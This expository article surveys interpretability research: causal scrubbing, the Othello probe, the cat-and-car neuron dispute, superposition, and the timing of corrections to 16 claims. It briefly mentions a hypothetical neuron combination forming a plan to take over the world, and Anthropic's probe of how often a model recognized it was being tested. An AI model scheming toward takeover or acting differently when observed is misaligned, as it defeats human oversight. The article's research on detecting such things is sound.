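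Redwood Research, the nonprofit behind the name circuit in GPT-2 small, published a strict test for circuit explanations in December 2022. The test, causal scrubbing, is a systematic form of activation patching. Any explanation of a circuit implies that some differences between inputs don't matter to a given component. If a head only tracks whether a name has occurred before, researchers should be able to replace its activation with one from any other sentence in which the name has occurred before. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps that the explanation permits and measures how much of the model's performance survives:

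$$\frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

Here $L$ is the model's average error, and "random" is a baseline whose answers are unrelated to the inputs. The result is 1 if the swaps do not hurt performance and 0 if they leave the model no better than the baseline. Redwood's researchers applied the test to their own explanation of a small network that checks whether parentheses balance, and to Anthropic's explanation of induction heads, which help a model continue repeated passages. Neither explanation recovered all of the performance, though a more detailed account of induction heads recovered more than the simple one. A wrong explanation can also score high, because two errors in it can cancel out.

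In the Othello case, an outsider started the correction and one of the original authors then joined him. In October 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. They found that its activations contained the state of the board, but apparently in nonlinear form. Probes with a hidden layer could identify which squares held black or white discs with few errors, while linear probes were wrong about a fifth of the time. In March 2023, Neel Nanda showed that a linear probe works well if it classifies discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white".

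A little algebra shows why the labels matter. Let $s$ be $+1$ if a disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be $+1$ when black is about to move and $-1$ when white is. The disc's color, with $+1$ for black, is then

$$c = s \cdot t.$$

If the network stores $s$ along one direction, a linear probe can find it, but the probe can't compute the color, because the color is a product of two quantities and a linear probe only computes weighted sums. It can still distinguish empty squares from occupied ones, which partly explains why the original linear probes had some success.

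Martin Wattenberg, one of the original authors, co-wrote the follow-up paper with Nanda and Andrew Lee later in 2023. They kept the main claim, that the network tracks the board, but replaced the explanation of how it does so. The correction took about five months.

Anthropic's interpretability team has qualified its own results in a series of short research notes. In October 2024, five months after the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, Esin Durmus and colleagues at the company tested steering with 29 latents related to social biases. Within a moderate range, steering shifted the model's answers without much harm to its general abilities, but latents labeled for one kind of bias sometimes affected other kinds too. A February 2025 note reported a problem with crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on several layers or models at once. The company had introduced them four months earlier, partly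 to find differences between two models, but the latents that seemed to belong to only one model were often hard to interpret. The team proposed a change in training to fix this. Anthropic continued to develop both methods. By contrast, it was researchers at MIT who tested Anthropic's claim about SAE classifiers.

### The neuron for cats and cars

In their 2020 paper *Zoom In*, Chris Olah, Cammarata and colleagues tried to explain Google's 2014 image classifier InceptionV1 neuron by neuron, but some neurons seemed to make no sense. The best known became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. The news aggregator HeadTopics identifies it as 4e:55 in *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. It responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars, according to AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons*. Olah and his colleagues saw nothing in common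 among these images and concluded that the network mixes unrelated concepts.

*Zoom In* also suggested how the mixing might happen. According to *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, a car detector in one layer seemed to connect to many neurons in the next, including some that looked like dog detectors. The *Zoom In* researchers thought the network was storing "car" in the spare capacity of these neurons, and that later layers could recover it from the combination. They called this superposition. If networks work this way, looking at one neuron at a time won't be enough to understand them.

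Cammarata now rejects both readings. He returned to a grid of cat and car images that he had seen hundreds of times, spent a few seconds considering what single thing they might show, and decided it was a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. It responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train as well, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it does not fire for a Doberman's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons of this kind, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share.

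He objects to the car-to-dog example for a different reason. If the network were storing "car" among the dog neurons, something in a later layer would have to read it back out, and he finds that nothing does. He also writes that he and Olah never showed another such circuit, that he never saw one, and that he knows of no other published example.

The pool tables and bullet trains are the best evidence for the V shape because they were not among the images that started the dispute. But "V-shaped" is a loose description, and anyone who has just thought of it will start to notice V shapes in all sorts of pictures. A fairer test would fix the description in advance and have other people use it to predict the neuron's response to new images, including cats and cars with no V in view. The cats' legs also need an explanation.

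HeadTopics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on October 30 to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. The essay and the 2020 paper now agree about what activates the neuron but differ about whether the grouping is arbitrary, which is a smaller disagreement than the first headlines suggested.

### Superposition or recursive generalization?

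Under superposition, a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron for concepts that rarely occur together, since these don't interfere with each other. Many pairings would work equally well, so knowing that a neuron responds to cats wouldn't help predict what else it responds to.

Cammarata proposes that most mixed neurons arise from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first detects one pattern and then branches into related ones as training continues. One neuron in a language model began with the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, even though the last pattern looks unrelated to the first. Cammarata and others had described the idea in a little-noticed subsection of a 2021 paper, before he had watched neurons develop during training.

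Some neurons may seem to respond to an arbitrary mixture of inputs only because the observer lacks some knowledge. The newsletter thezvi quotes one of Cammarata's examples, a neuron in a large language model that fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali text and on strings in Base64, a code that turns text into seemingly random characters. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but the decoded strings contained words with "pr", and the Bengali also led back to "pr" when he translated it.

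Such examples can't show how common superposition is, because a determined observer can find a link between almost any two things. Cammarata's experiments retraining InceptionV1 are better evidence. Early researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer. He kept the network's size and training data the same but added architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, the mixing should have persisted, because the number of neurons had not changed.

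He also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network has several more specific ones. Superposition would instead lead one to expect more unrelated mixtures in the smaller versions. When he retrained the original architecture, its later layers were messy again, so his new tools alone cannot explain the improvement. He then followed the least legible neurons he could find and concluded that even these had grown to include neighboring concepts.

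What counts as easy to interpret is a matter of judgment, and here the person who proposed the hypothesis made that judgment. Cammarata has put the improved network online, so others can browse the neurons for themselves.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), an earlier SAE study of the same network, treated superposition as the likely cause of the polysemantic neurons. Its SAEs split some of these neurons into more specific features, which is consistent with both hypotheses, since an SAE might separate cats from cars whether they share a V shape or have nothing in common. But the SAEs also found additional curve detectors that had not been apparent in individual neurons. This is harder to reconcile with Cammarata's view because it suggests that some of the network's features exist only as combinations of neurons.

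### Why the percentages are not comparable

News reports compare Cammarata's new figures with a much lower one from 2023, when he worked at OpenAI and helped produce GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. Each figure measures something different, so they are not directly comparable.

| Figure | Network | What the researchers counted | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | A short description predicts over half the variance in activation |
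| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | A random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that only 5,203 neurons met the 2023 criterion. Explaining half the variance requires a correlation of about 0.71 between predicted and real activations, because $0.71^2 \approx 0.5$. A neuron could fail for reasons that had little to do with its own meaning, since GPT-4 might have described it badly, or described it well and then predicted its activations badly.

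Both figures come from the same network, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% can only reflect the change in criterion and tools. The sample is large enough, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. But it is much easier to show that a neuron has "one main meaning" than to predict how strongly it fires on each token. A neuron that fires mostly for ships but at unpredictable strengths would pass the new test and could fail the old one.

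The third figure comes from Qwen3-32B, a far newer and larger model from the Chinese company Alibaba. thezvi quotes Cammarata as writing that bigger models learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognize, so the percentage could have risen even without better tools.

The unit changed as well. A pole is the positive or the negative end of a neuron's activity. Neurons in GPT-2 hardly go below zero, so only one end is worth describing. Recent models such as Qwen3 use a design in which a neuron multiplies two numbers computed from its input $x$:

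$$a = \operatorname{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x).$$

The first factor works as a gate and is close to zero when the gate is shut. When the gate is open, the sign of the second factor determines the sign of $a$. The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is a fixed list of numbers, so strong positive and strong negative activations push the model in opposite directions.

Suppose a neuron's positive pole responds to cats and its negative pole to tax law. Each pole has a single job, but the neuron has two unrelated ones. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, only $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of neurons have one main job at each pole, and even those two jobs may differ. Treating the poles separately can be reasonable because they have opposite effects on the model, but it produces a higher percentage than counting whole neurons.

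Cammarata estimates that another 7% or so of the poles in Qwen3-32B have two related jobs and that 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He warns in a note that these shares depend on how far into the weak activations one looks. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The researcher has to decide whether that counts as one job or several. When he looked at strong activations in smaller samples, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He calls the percentages a rough guide and says he included one because early readers felt lost without a number.

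Some conclusions changed for good reason when tools improved. Some of the Titanic neuron's activations had seemed unrelated because the earlier tool used only the text before each token. In many of these cases, the next word was "boat", and the neuron was helping to predict it.

The essay's figures cannot show how much of the increase comes from the networks themselves. Measuring that would require applying one criterion to both models and counting the same unit in each.

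### The objections

thezvi quotes one observer who noticed that the people praising the essay most were OpenAI employees who don't work on interpretability, while specialists such as Leo Gao called it fine. Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, told people that it was interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports his complaint that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

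Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had one clear meaning. He argues that knowing part of what each neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because neurons act in combination. In a deliberately silly example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Someone could therefore know what every neuron means without knowing what the model will do.

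Cammarata partly agrees. His program includes studying how neurons connect, and he expects each explanation to make the next one easier, as in a crossword. He suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but labels the suggestion highly speculative. The 2025 DeepMind post showed that Nanda had already turned away from SAEs as the main hope, so Nanda's doubts are hard to dismiss as a defense of his own method.

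The idea of returning to neurons predated Cammarata's essay. In January 2026, nine months earlier, Aryaman Arora and colleagues reported that neurons were about as sparse a basis for describing circuits in language models as SAE latents, so an explanation in terms of neurons did not need many more parts. That result challenged the practical reason for preferring SAEs, but it did not settle what the neurons mean or why their meanings are grouped as they are. Cammarata added an account of how the groupings arise and withdrew the best-known evidence for the older account.

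He was an original author of the claim and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup that had no part in the 2020 paper. Goodfire has an interest in the answer, having reached a valuation of $1.25 billion on the promise of making models understandable. But the correction put his own reputation at risk, because he had to say in public that he had misread a picture he had studied for years.

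### What has appeared since

On November 10, Goodfire published the promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. All five authors, including Cammarata, work at Goodfire, so the paper is not an independent test.

They first set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero on each pass through the model, which increased its loss (the average error in predicting text) by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations in the top or bottom 3% of its range. These results support Cammarata's decision to concentrate on strong activations. But an average over ordinary text can hide damage to rare behaviors, and those worry safety researchers most.

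Next, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what counts as a single concept. "Most" is also weaker than the essay's 90%, which came from a different model.

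The last set of experiments addresses the weakness in the 2023 scores more directly. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers checked whether it was good enough to do three things:

- A judge model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the damage from switching neurons off, measured against the most that could be repaired.
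- The agents wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random text seldom reveals that a description is too broad. Huang and colleagues had found this weakness in OpenAI's scores. The repair experiment is harder to pass with a vague description, because it measures whether the simulated activations serve the same function in the model as the neuron's real ones.

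The anonymous LessWrong author testingthewaters (2026) replied to both Goodfire publications four days later in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. They praised the work but noted that nobody knows whether the techniques apply to commercial models whose architectures are secret. They also pointed out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems in situations the training data did not cover. The Goodfire descriptions come from ordinary text, and a neuron that behaves predictably on that text may not do so elsewhere.

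The closest thing to an outside check came from two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship program. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

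One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B shows why descriptions based on a neuron's inputs and on its effect on the output can disagree. It is active for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the fourth Gospel's author. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output the word "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't include the name.

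These results fit Cammarata's broader view that neurons are easier to read than researchers had thought. They don't show that a neuron's inputs always share a feature. The John neuron, for example, passes this test even though its inputs are unrelated. A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), used neurons to detect harmful text without any training. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. SAEs had also had trouble beating this kind of baseline.

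A search found no test of the V-shape reading by anyone outside Goodfire, so the correction is still only proposed, about six and a half years after the original claim. InceptionV1 is public and small by current standards, so an outside group could repeat the retraining experiments and check the neuron on new images.

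## How long does a correction take?

The new reading of the cat-and-car neuron came six and a half years after *Zoom In*, which is unusually late. In 16 better-settled cases, the median time from a claim to the first experiment against it was nine months, with a range of three to 53 months. The lag was much longer for claims from before 2020 than for recent ones, but most of that difference may come from how cases get onto the list.

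### Sixteen claims and their corrections

The dates below are when claims and corrections first appeared as a preprint or post, which can differ from their publication dates. For example, the two accounts of group multiplication were published in 2023 and 2024, but their first versions are only ten months apart. Researchers who developed competing methods fit none of the six classes of corrector, so they have their own class here. Where a paper's authors fall into two classes, the table lists both.

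| Claim | First public | First test against it | Lag (months) | Correctors | Kind of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights show which words mattered | Sep 2014 | Jain and Wallace, Feb 2019 | 53 | University | Narrowed |
| Guided backpropagation shows what drove the answer | Dec 2014 | Comparison of maps across classes, Oct 2016 | 22 | Competing method | False |
| LRP assigns importance to pixels | Jul 2015 | Kindermans and colleagues, Nov 2017 | 28 | Competing method, another company | Narrowed |
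| Integrated gradients assigns importance to pixels | Mar 2017 | Kindermans and colleagues, Nov 2017 | 8 | Competing method, colleagues | Narrowed |
| Explanations barely change in random networks | Feb 2018 | Sundararajan and Taly, Jun 2018 | 4 | Colleagues | Narrowed |
| Scrambling shows which saliency methods to reject | Oct 2018 | Kokhlikyan and colleagues, Jun 2021 | 32 | Another company | Narrowed |
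| Causal tracing shows where to edit a fact | Feb 2022 | Hase and colleagues, Jan 2023 | 11 | Competing method, another company | False |
| A network stores the Othello board nonlinearly | Oct 2022 | Nanda, Mar 2023 | 5 | Independent | Re-explained |
| A circuit of 26 heads faithfully reproduces name choice | Nov 2022 | Miller and colleagues, Jul 2024 | 20 | Nonprofit and independent | Narrowed |
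| CCS finds what a model knows | Dec 2022 | Roger, Mar 2023 | 3 | Nonprofit or independent | False |
| Networks learn group multiplication in one particular way | Feb 2023 | Stander and colleagues, Dec 2023 | 10 | Nonprofit, university | Re-explained |
| DAS finds the direction that carries information | Mar 2023 | Makelov and colleagues, Nov 2023 | 8 | Invested insider, independent | Narrowed |
| High-scoring descriptions of neurons are accurate | May 2023 | Huang, Geiger and colleagues, Sep 2023 | 4 | Competing method | Narrowed |
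| SAE latents are good units for understanding a model | Sep 2023 | Chaudhary and Geiger, Sep 2024 | 12 | Competing method | Less useful |
| SAE classifiers slightly outperform ordinary ones | Oct 2024 | Kantamneni and colleagues, Feb 2025 | 4 | Invested insiders | Less useful |
| Crosscoders isolate what differs between two models | Oct 2024 | Anthropic's own team, Feb 2025 | 4 | Original authors | Narrowed |

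The table omits the cat-and-car neuron because nobody outside Goodfire has confirmed the new reading. Adding it would raise the median to ten months and the maximum to 79. The table also omits a possible case with an imprecise date. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the team that studied 113 datasets, mentions a post from "a few months ago" and describes the team's results as "now substantially more negative". Any lag under eight months would lower the median to eight.

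Only three of the corrections show a claim to be false, with lags of 3, 11 and 22 months. Nine narrow a claim, two replace its explanation, and two show that a method is less useful than people had thought.

| Group | Cases | Median lag (months) | Individual lags or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | 9 | 3–53 |
| Claims before 2020 | 6 | 25 | 4–53 |
| Claims from 2020 to 2022 | 4 | 8 | 3–20 |
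| Claims from 2023 on | 6 | 6 | 4–12 |
| Authors of a competing method | 6 | 11.5 | 4–28 |
| Nonprofit or independent researchers | 5 | 8 | 3–20 |
| Another company | 3 | 28 | 11–32 |
| Colleagues of the original authors | 2 | too few | 4 and 8 |
| Invested insiders | 2 | too few | 4 and 8 |
| Universities with no earlier stake | 2 | too few | 10 and 53 |
| Original authors | 1 | too few | 4 |

The classes add up to 21 because five corrections count twice. The class medians are weak evidence of who corrects fastest. All five claims tested by nonprofit or independent researchers came out between October 2022 and March 2023, while two of the three tested by another company date from before 2020. With so few cases, we can't separate the effect of who made the correction from the effect of when the claim appeared.

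Seven of the 16 lags would be different or missing if a few researchers had chosen other projects. Nanda worked on three of the corrections, Geiger worked on two others, and the constant-shift paper by Kindermans and colleagues accounts for two more.

### How the answer depends on the definition

The lag for CCS, the method for finding a model's beliefs without labels, is three months only because the table uses the first experiment that undercuts a claim. Huben's objection came within the first month, but it was an argument without an experiment. Three later results could each count as the decisive test:

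- In March 2023, after three months, Roger showed that the consistency conditions do not single out one probe, though not that any probe had missed the truth.
- After about seven months, Levinstein and Herrmann reported that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth, which is a direct failure.
- In December 2023, after 12 months, Farquhar and colleagues published their proof and the experiments that went with it.

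After three months, people had reason to hesitate before relying on CCS, but they didn't learn whether a better version of the experiment could rescue Burns and colleagues' argument for the method until the proof came at 12 months. The median for claims from 2020 to 2022 is based on only four cases, so using 12 months instead of three raises it from 8 months to 11.5.

Sparse autoencoders are harder to date because the start of the interval is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues published their paper in September 2023, and Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* followed on October 5. Both were about small models, so someone mainly interested in commercial models might start counting in May 2024, when Anthropic published its results on Claude 3 Sonnet.

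| Possible decisive test of SAEs | Months from September 2023 | Months from May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and Geiger, Sep 2024: latents struggle to match neurons | 12 | 4 |
| Heap and colleagues, Jan 2025: similar scores on random networks | 16 | 8 |
| Kantamneni and colleagues, Feb 2025: no average gain over baselines | 17 | 9 |
| Smith and colleagues, Mar 2025: worse at detecting harmful requests | 18 | 10 |
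| Korznikov and colleagues, Feb 2026: good scores from partly random SAEs | 29 | 21 |

The lag can therefore range from 4 to 29 months. The tests also examine different things. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) distinguish four questions about an SAE: whether it recovers the structure it should, whether descriptions of its latents predict anything, whether the model computes with those latents, and whether they help with a task. A good result on one does not imply a good result on another, so each question has its own lag. Chaudhary and Geiger tested usefulness, and Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data to test recovery 17 months later.

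Another choice is a test of Anthropic's original wording. The abstract offered evidence of "better units of analysis than individual neurons", so the test has to compare latents with neurons. Chaudhary and Geiger made that comparison for stored facts after 11 months. Arora and colleagues made it for circuits after 27 months, in January 2026, and found that neurons were about as sparse a basis as latents.

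The overall median stays between 8 and 10.5 months whichever of the dates above are used for CCS and SAEs. The medians for smaller groups may not be accurate to within a few months.

### Why recent corrections look fast

The medians for the three periods are 25, 8 and 6 months, which looks like a large speed-up. But a claim made at date $c$ with lag $L$ can appear in the table only if

$$c + L \le T,$$

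where $T$ is today. A claim from October 2024 can have a lag of at most about two years so far. If its correction takes four years, it will be missing from the table until 2028. Statisticians call this right truncation, and it shortens the lags of recent claims far more than those of old ones. The cat-and-car neuron is a good example, since even five years after *Zoom In* it would have been missing from any such table.

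One remedy is to give every period the same amount of time by counting only corrections that arrived within 24 months, since the youngest claims in the table are about two years old. This excludes three of the six old claims, which took 28, 32 and 53 months to correct. The median for the remaining three is eight months, the same as for claims from 2020 to 2022, and the median for claims from 2023 on is six. The difference between the medians for the oldest and newest claims shrinks from 19 months to two.

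No list of prominent uncorrected claims exists, but a hypothetical example shows how leaving them out can lower the median. Suppose that three well-known claims made since 2023 are wrong in some respect but have gone more than a year without a correction. Adding them brings the recent group to nine claims and raises its median from 6 months to 10. With six such claims instead of three, the median is more than 12 months, and we can't say how much more because half of the lags haven't ended. Older claims can also remain uncorrected, so the figure of 25 months is probably too low as well.

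This calculation should exclude true claims, because they will never be corrected. We cannot tell today which uncorrected claims are true, so we cannot determine the size of the bias from the cases alone.

The fame of the papers also distorts the lags. OpenAI's neuron explanations and CCS attracted critics within months, partly because many people had read about them. The median of nine months would therefore be a poor guide to how long an error in a typical paper goes uncorrected.

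A small speed-up could still be real. The table neither shows one nor rules it out.

### How long a known test takes to reach a new method

Adebayo and colleagues published the random-network control for saliency maps in October 2018. Heap and colleagues applied it to SAEs in a January 2025 preprint, more than six years later. SAEs for language models became popular only in 2023, so this gap overstates how slow SAE researchers were.

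SAEs had passed the control twice before anyone reported a failure. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic ran it in their first SAE paper, in October 2023. They shuffled the numbers inside each weight matrix of their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file", and the team could make little sense of most others. According to Heap and colleagues, automated description scores also distinguished the trained model from the random one. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on networks trained on chess games, and SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from the trained networks.

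Model size seems to explain the different outcomes. In the Bristol experiments, latents from randomized versions of the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, had relatively low description scores. The gap between trained and random networks narrowed in the larger models, up to almost 7 billion parameters. Anthropic's result was probably right for a one-layer model, but it did not hold for the models people cared about. It took 15 months for someone to show this, which is the fairer measure of how long it took to catch the problem using the known test.

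In December 2025, more than seven years after the saliency test, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* still had to argue that researchers should test findings against explicit alternatives, so such controls were evidently not yet routine. The title refers to a brain-imaging study that showed a dead salmon pictures of people and, using the standard analyses of the time, found apparent signs of social emotion.

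### When did researchers change what they did?

The uptake lag was shortest at Google DeepMind, where the people who made the correction were also the ones who had to change their practice. In an earlier progress update, the interpretability team had named two main goals, scaling SAEs to larger models and studying their basic science. On March 26, 2025, Nanda and his colleagues published a post announcing both the negative result and the decision to stop prioritizing that research. The uptake lag is zero if measured from the team's own test, and about six months if measured from Chaudhary and Geiger's test in September 2024. But the parallel negative results that the team named as reasons came after Chaudhary and Geiger's test, and the one by Kantamneni and colleagues appeared only about a month before the post.

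The same team released a much larger collection of SAEs, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), on December 19, almost nine months after the negative result. It covers every layer of ten models with up to 27 billion parameters. In the technical paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain the release as a response to "a surge of recent work using SAEs", so that work had evidently continued after DeepMind changed its priorities.

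Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that the team has deprioritized fundamental research on SAEs but hopes the collection will be useful to others. Corrections still affected how the team built it. The team used a version of the Matryoshka method in training to reduce feature absorption, the fault that Chanin and colleagues had described 15 months earlier. It also penalized latents that are active very often. Smith and colleagues had warned that such latents can be hard to interpret even when the usual average scores don't drop.

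Outside DeepMind, the best available count shows no decline. Of the 138 studies in Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey, one is from 2023, 18 are from 2024, 53 are from 2025, and 66 are from 2026, even though the count stops at October 12.

These figures have serious limits as a before-and-after comparison. The survey dates each study by the version it cites, so a 2024 preprint that a conference published in 2025 counts as 2025, and the 2025 studies can't be separated into those from before and after March. Lamsiyah and colleagues also selected studies for relevance to language processing, and warn that the yearly totals are not a growth curve. The whole field was expanding too. A database search described in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) found three publications with the keyword "mechanistic interpretability" in 2022, nine in 2023 and 23 in 2024. The number of SAE papers could therefore have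 increased even if the corrections persuaded some people to leave SAE research.

The topics of the papers in the survey may have changed. Studies mainly about SAE design fell from 28% of the total in 2024 to 23% in 2025 and 15% in 2026. Studies of speech or of several kinds of data, such as text with images, rose from one in 2025 to 11 in 2026. This would fit a shift in which researchers work less on improving SAEs and more on using them, as DeepMind recommended for itself. But the number of design studies hardly changed (12 in 2025 and 10 in the shorter 2026 period), and the shares may partly reflect what the survey's authors looked for.

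A paper from autumn 2026 shows how some SAE researchers have responded to the criticism. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls SAEs a central tool and cites several of the negative results, including the one on partly random SAEs, then looks for a specific fault and a way to fix it. It tests whether a latent that is active on a sentence stays active when the sentence is reworded. In TopK SAEs, rare latents often don't. Raising the number of latents allowed per input from 32 to 128 made the reconstruction more accurate but reduced the share of cases in which rare latents stayed active from about 65% to 50%. An extra training term raised that share by almost nine percentage points on new texts.

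*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) examines how much training data an SAE needs by comparing small training runs with one on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, an SAE's reconstructions were already close to those of the full run, but only 2% of its latents strictly matched latents from that run. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. In early 2025, Paulo and Belrose had raised doubts about whether separately trained SAEs learn the same latents, and less than two years later this paper treats such agreement as a routine measurement. It also reports all eight of its SAEBench measures in their default settings, although Chanin advised against two SAEBench measures in an audit the same year. The audit may have come too late for the researchers to act on it.

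Advice on baselines has also changed. Lamsiyah and colleagues tell researchers to compare SAE classifiers with ordinary probes that have access to the same information, citing Kantamneni and colleagues. The correction became advice in a survey within about 20 months. The survey also describes a 2026 benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language, in which a simple direction computed from the plain activations scored 84.5 and its SAE counterpart scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the gap can't be attributed to the SAE alone. Still, the benchmark compared the SAE method with a simpler one, which Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration in 2024 had not done.

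The change looked more abrupt to outsiders. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the disappointments of 2024 and 2025 led researchers to give up hope of a single technique that would explain everything. The blog says the field relies heavily on linear probes, and reports that Anthropic used one to estimate how often its Claude Mythos model recognized that it was being tested. This fairly describes the lower expectations, but the work continued, as the survey's 66 studies from 2026 show.

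It is unknown when, or whether, researchers generally changed how they use saliency maps. Guided backpropagation was still prominent enough for Yona and Greenfeld to include it in their experiments in 2021, and for Binder and colleagues to do so in 2022, but this doesn't show that researchers still relied on it. Medical imaging would be the most important field to check, because the 2018 test produced nearly identical maps of a bone X-ray from a trained network and a random one. It is also unknown whether researchers in that field stopped using the method after the test.

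Citation counts alone can't show whether researchers have taken a correction into account, because people cite a paper to criticize it as well as to use it. How a paper cites earlier work is more informative. In one sentence of their introduction, Huang, Jiang and colleagues cite the name circuit, causal tracing and OpenAI's neuron explanations as examples of making networks inspectable. They don't mention there that later tests had refuted or narrowed claims about all three. In the next paragraph, they cite detailed criticism of SAEs, their own method. One paper can't establish a pattern, but it shows that researchers can follow corrections to their own method closely and still cite neighboring work as if nobody had corrected it.

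## Why are some claims checked sooner than others?

Four conditions help explain why some claims were tested within months and others only after years. Critics work faster if they have access to the model, the code and data are public, both sides agree on what success means, and a rerun takes few resources. These conditions often occur together, so we can't tell from the 16 measured lags how much each one matters, but individual cases show how each one speeds up testing.

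Testing a claim about a model requires access to that model. The Stanford group could retest OpenAI's neuron descriptions within four months because anyone can download GPT-2 XL. Outsiders can't directly correct claims that only a model's owner can test, so a table of known corrections underestimates the effect of closed models.

Missing data can make a test less conclusive without delaying it. The MIT team that challenged Anthropic's claim about SAE classifiers took only four months, but it had to use its own datasets. Missing code has a similar effect. Bai and colleagues found that the public code for a study on erasing concepts from language models lacked the scripts for the probing experiments and attack tests, so nobody could rerun those parts.

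Two sides can settle a dispute more easily when they agree on how to measure success. Sundararajan and Taly could answer the first scrambling test of saliency maps within months because both sides accepted rank correlation as a measure and disagreed only about how to compute it. The two groups disputing distributed alignment search got similar measurements but still disagreed because they had no shared definition of a true explanation.

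Rerunning experiments also takes people's time. Human experts in the study by Bai and colleagues spent an average of 2.2 hours checking each research output, and often more than 3.35 hours when people had written the code. That is enough time to rerun experiments and fill in a checklist, but designing a new experiment that could disprove an explanation takes far longer.

### Small networks that multiply permutations

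In the dispute over group multiplication, critics had nearly ideal conditions for checking the claims. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two of these rearrangements, or permutations, and must output the single permutation equivalent to doing both in turn. It has one hidden layer, and there are only 14,400 possible inputs, so researchers can test them all.

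Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network solves the task with matrices. Mathematicians can assign each permutation $a$ a matrix $\rho(a)$ in such a way that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two permutations. In the matrix account, the network does the following:

1. It converts the inputs $a$ and $b$ into $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
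2. It multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. It scores every possible answer $c$ by the trace of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, which is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The right answer gives the identity matrix, which has the highest trace.

Ten months later, Stander, Yu and colleagues trained the same kind of network and found no matrix multiplication (*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, 2023). In their account, the network tracks sets of permutations called cosets, such as all the permutations that put a certain object in a certain position, and then gives the highest score to the answer that shares the most cosets with the correct result.

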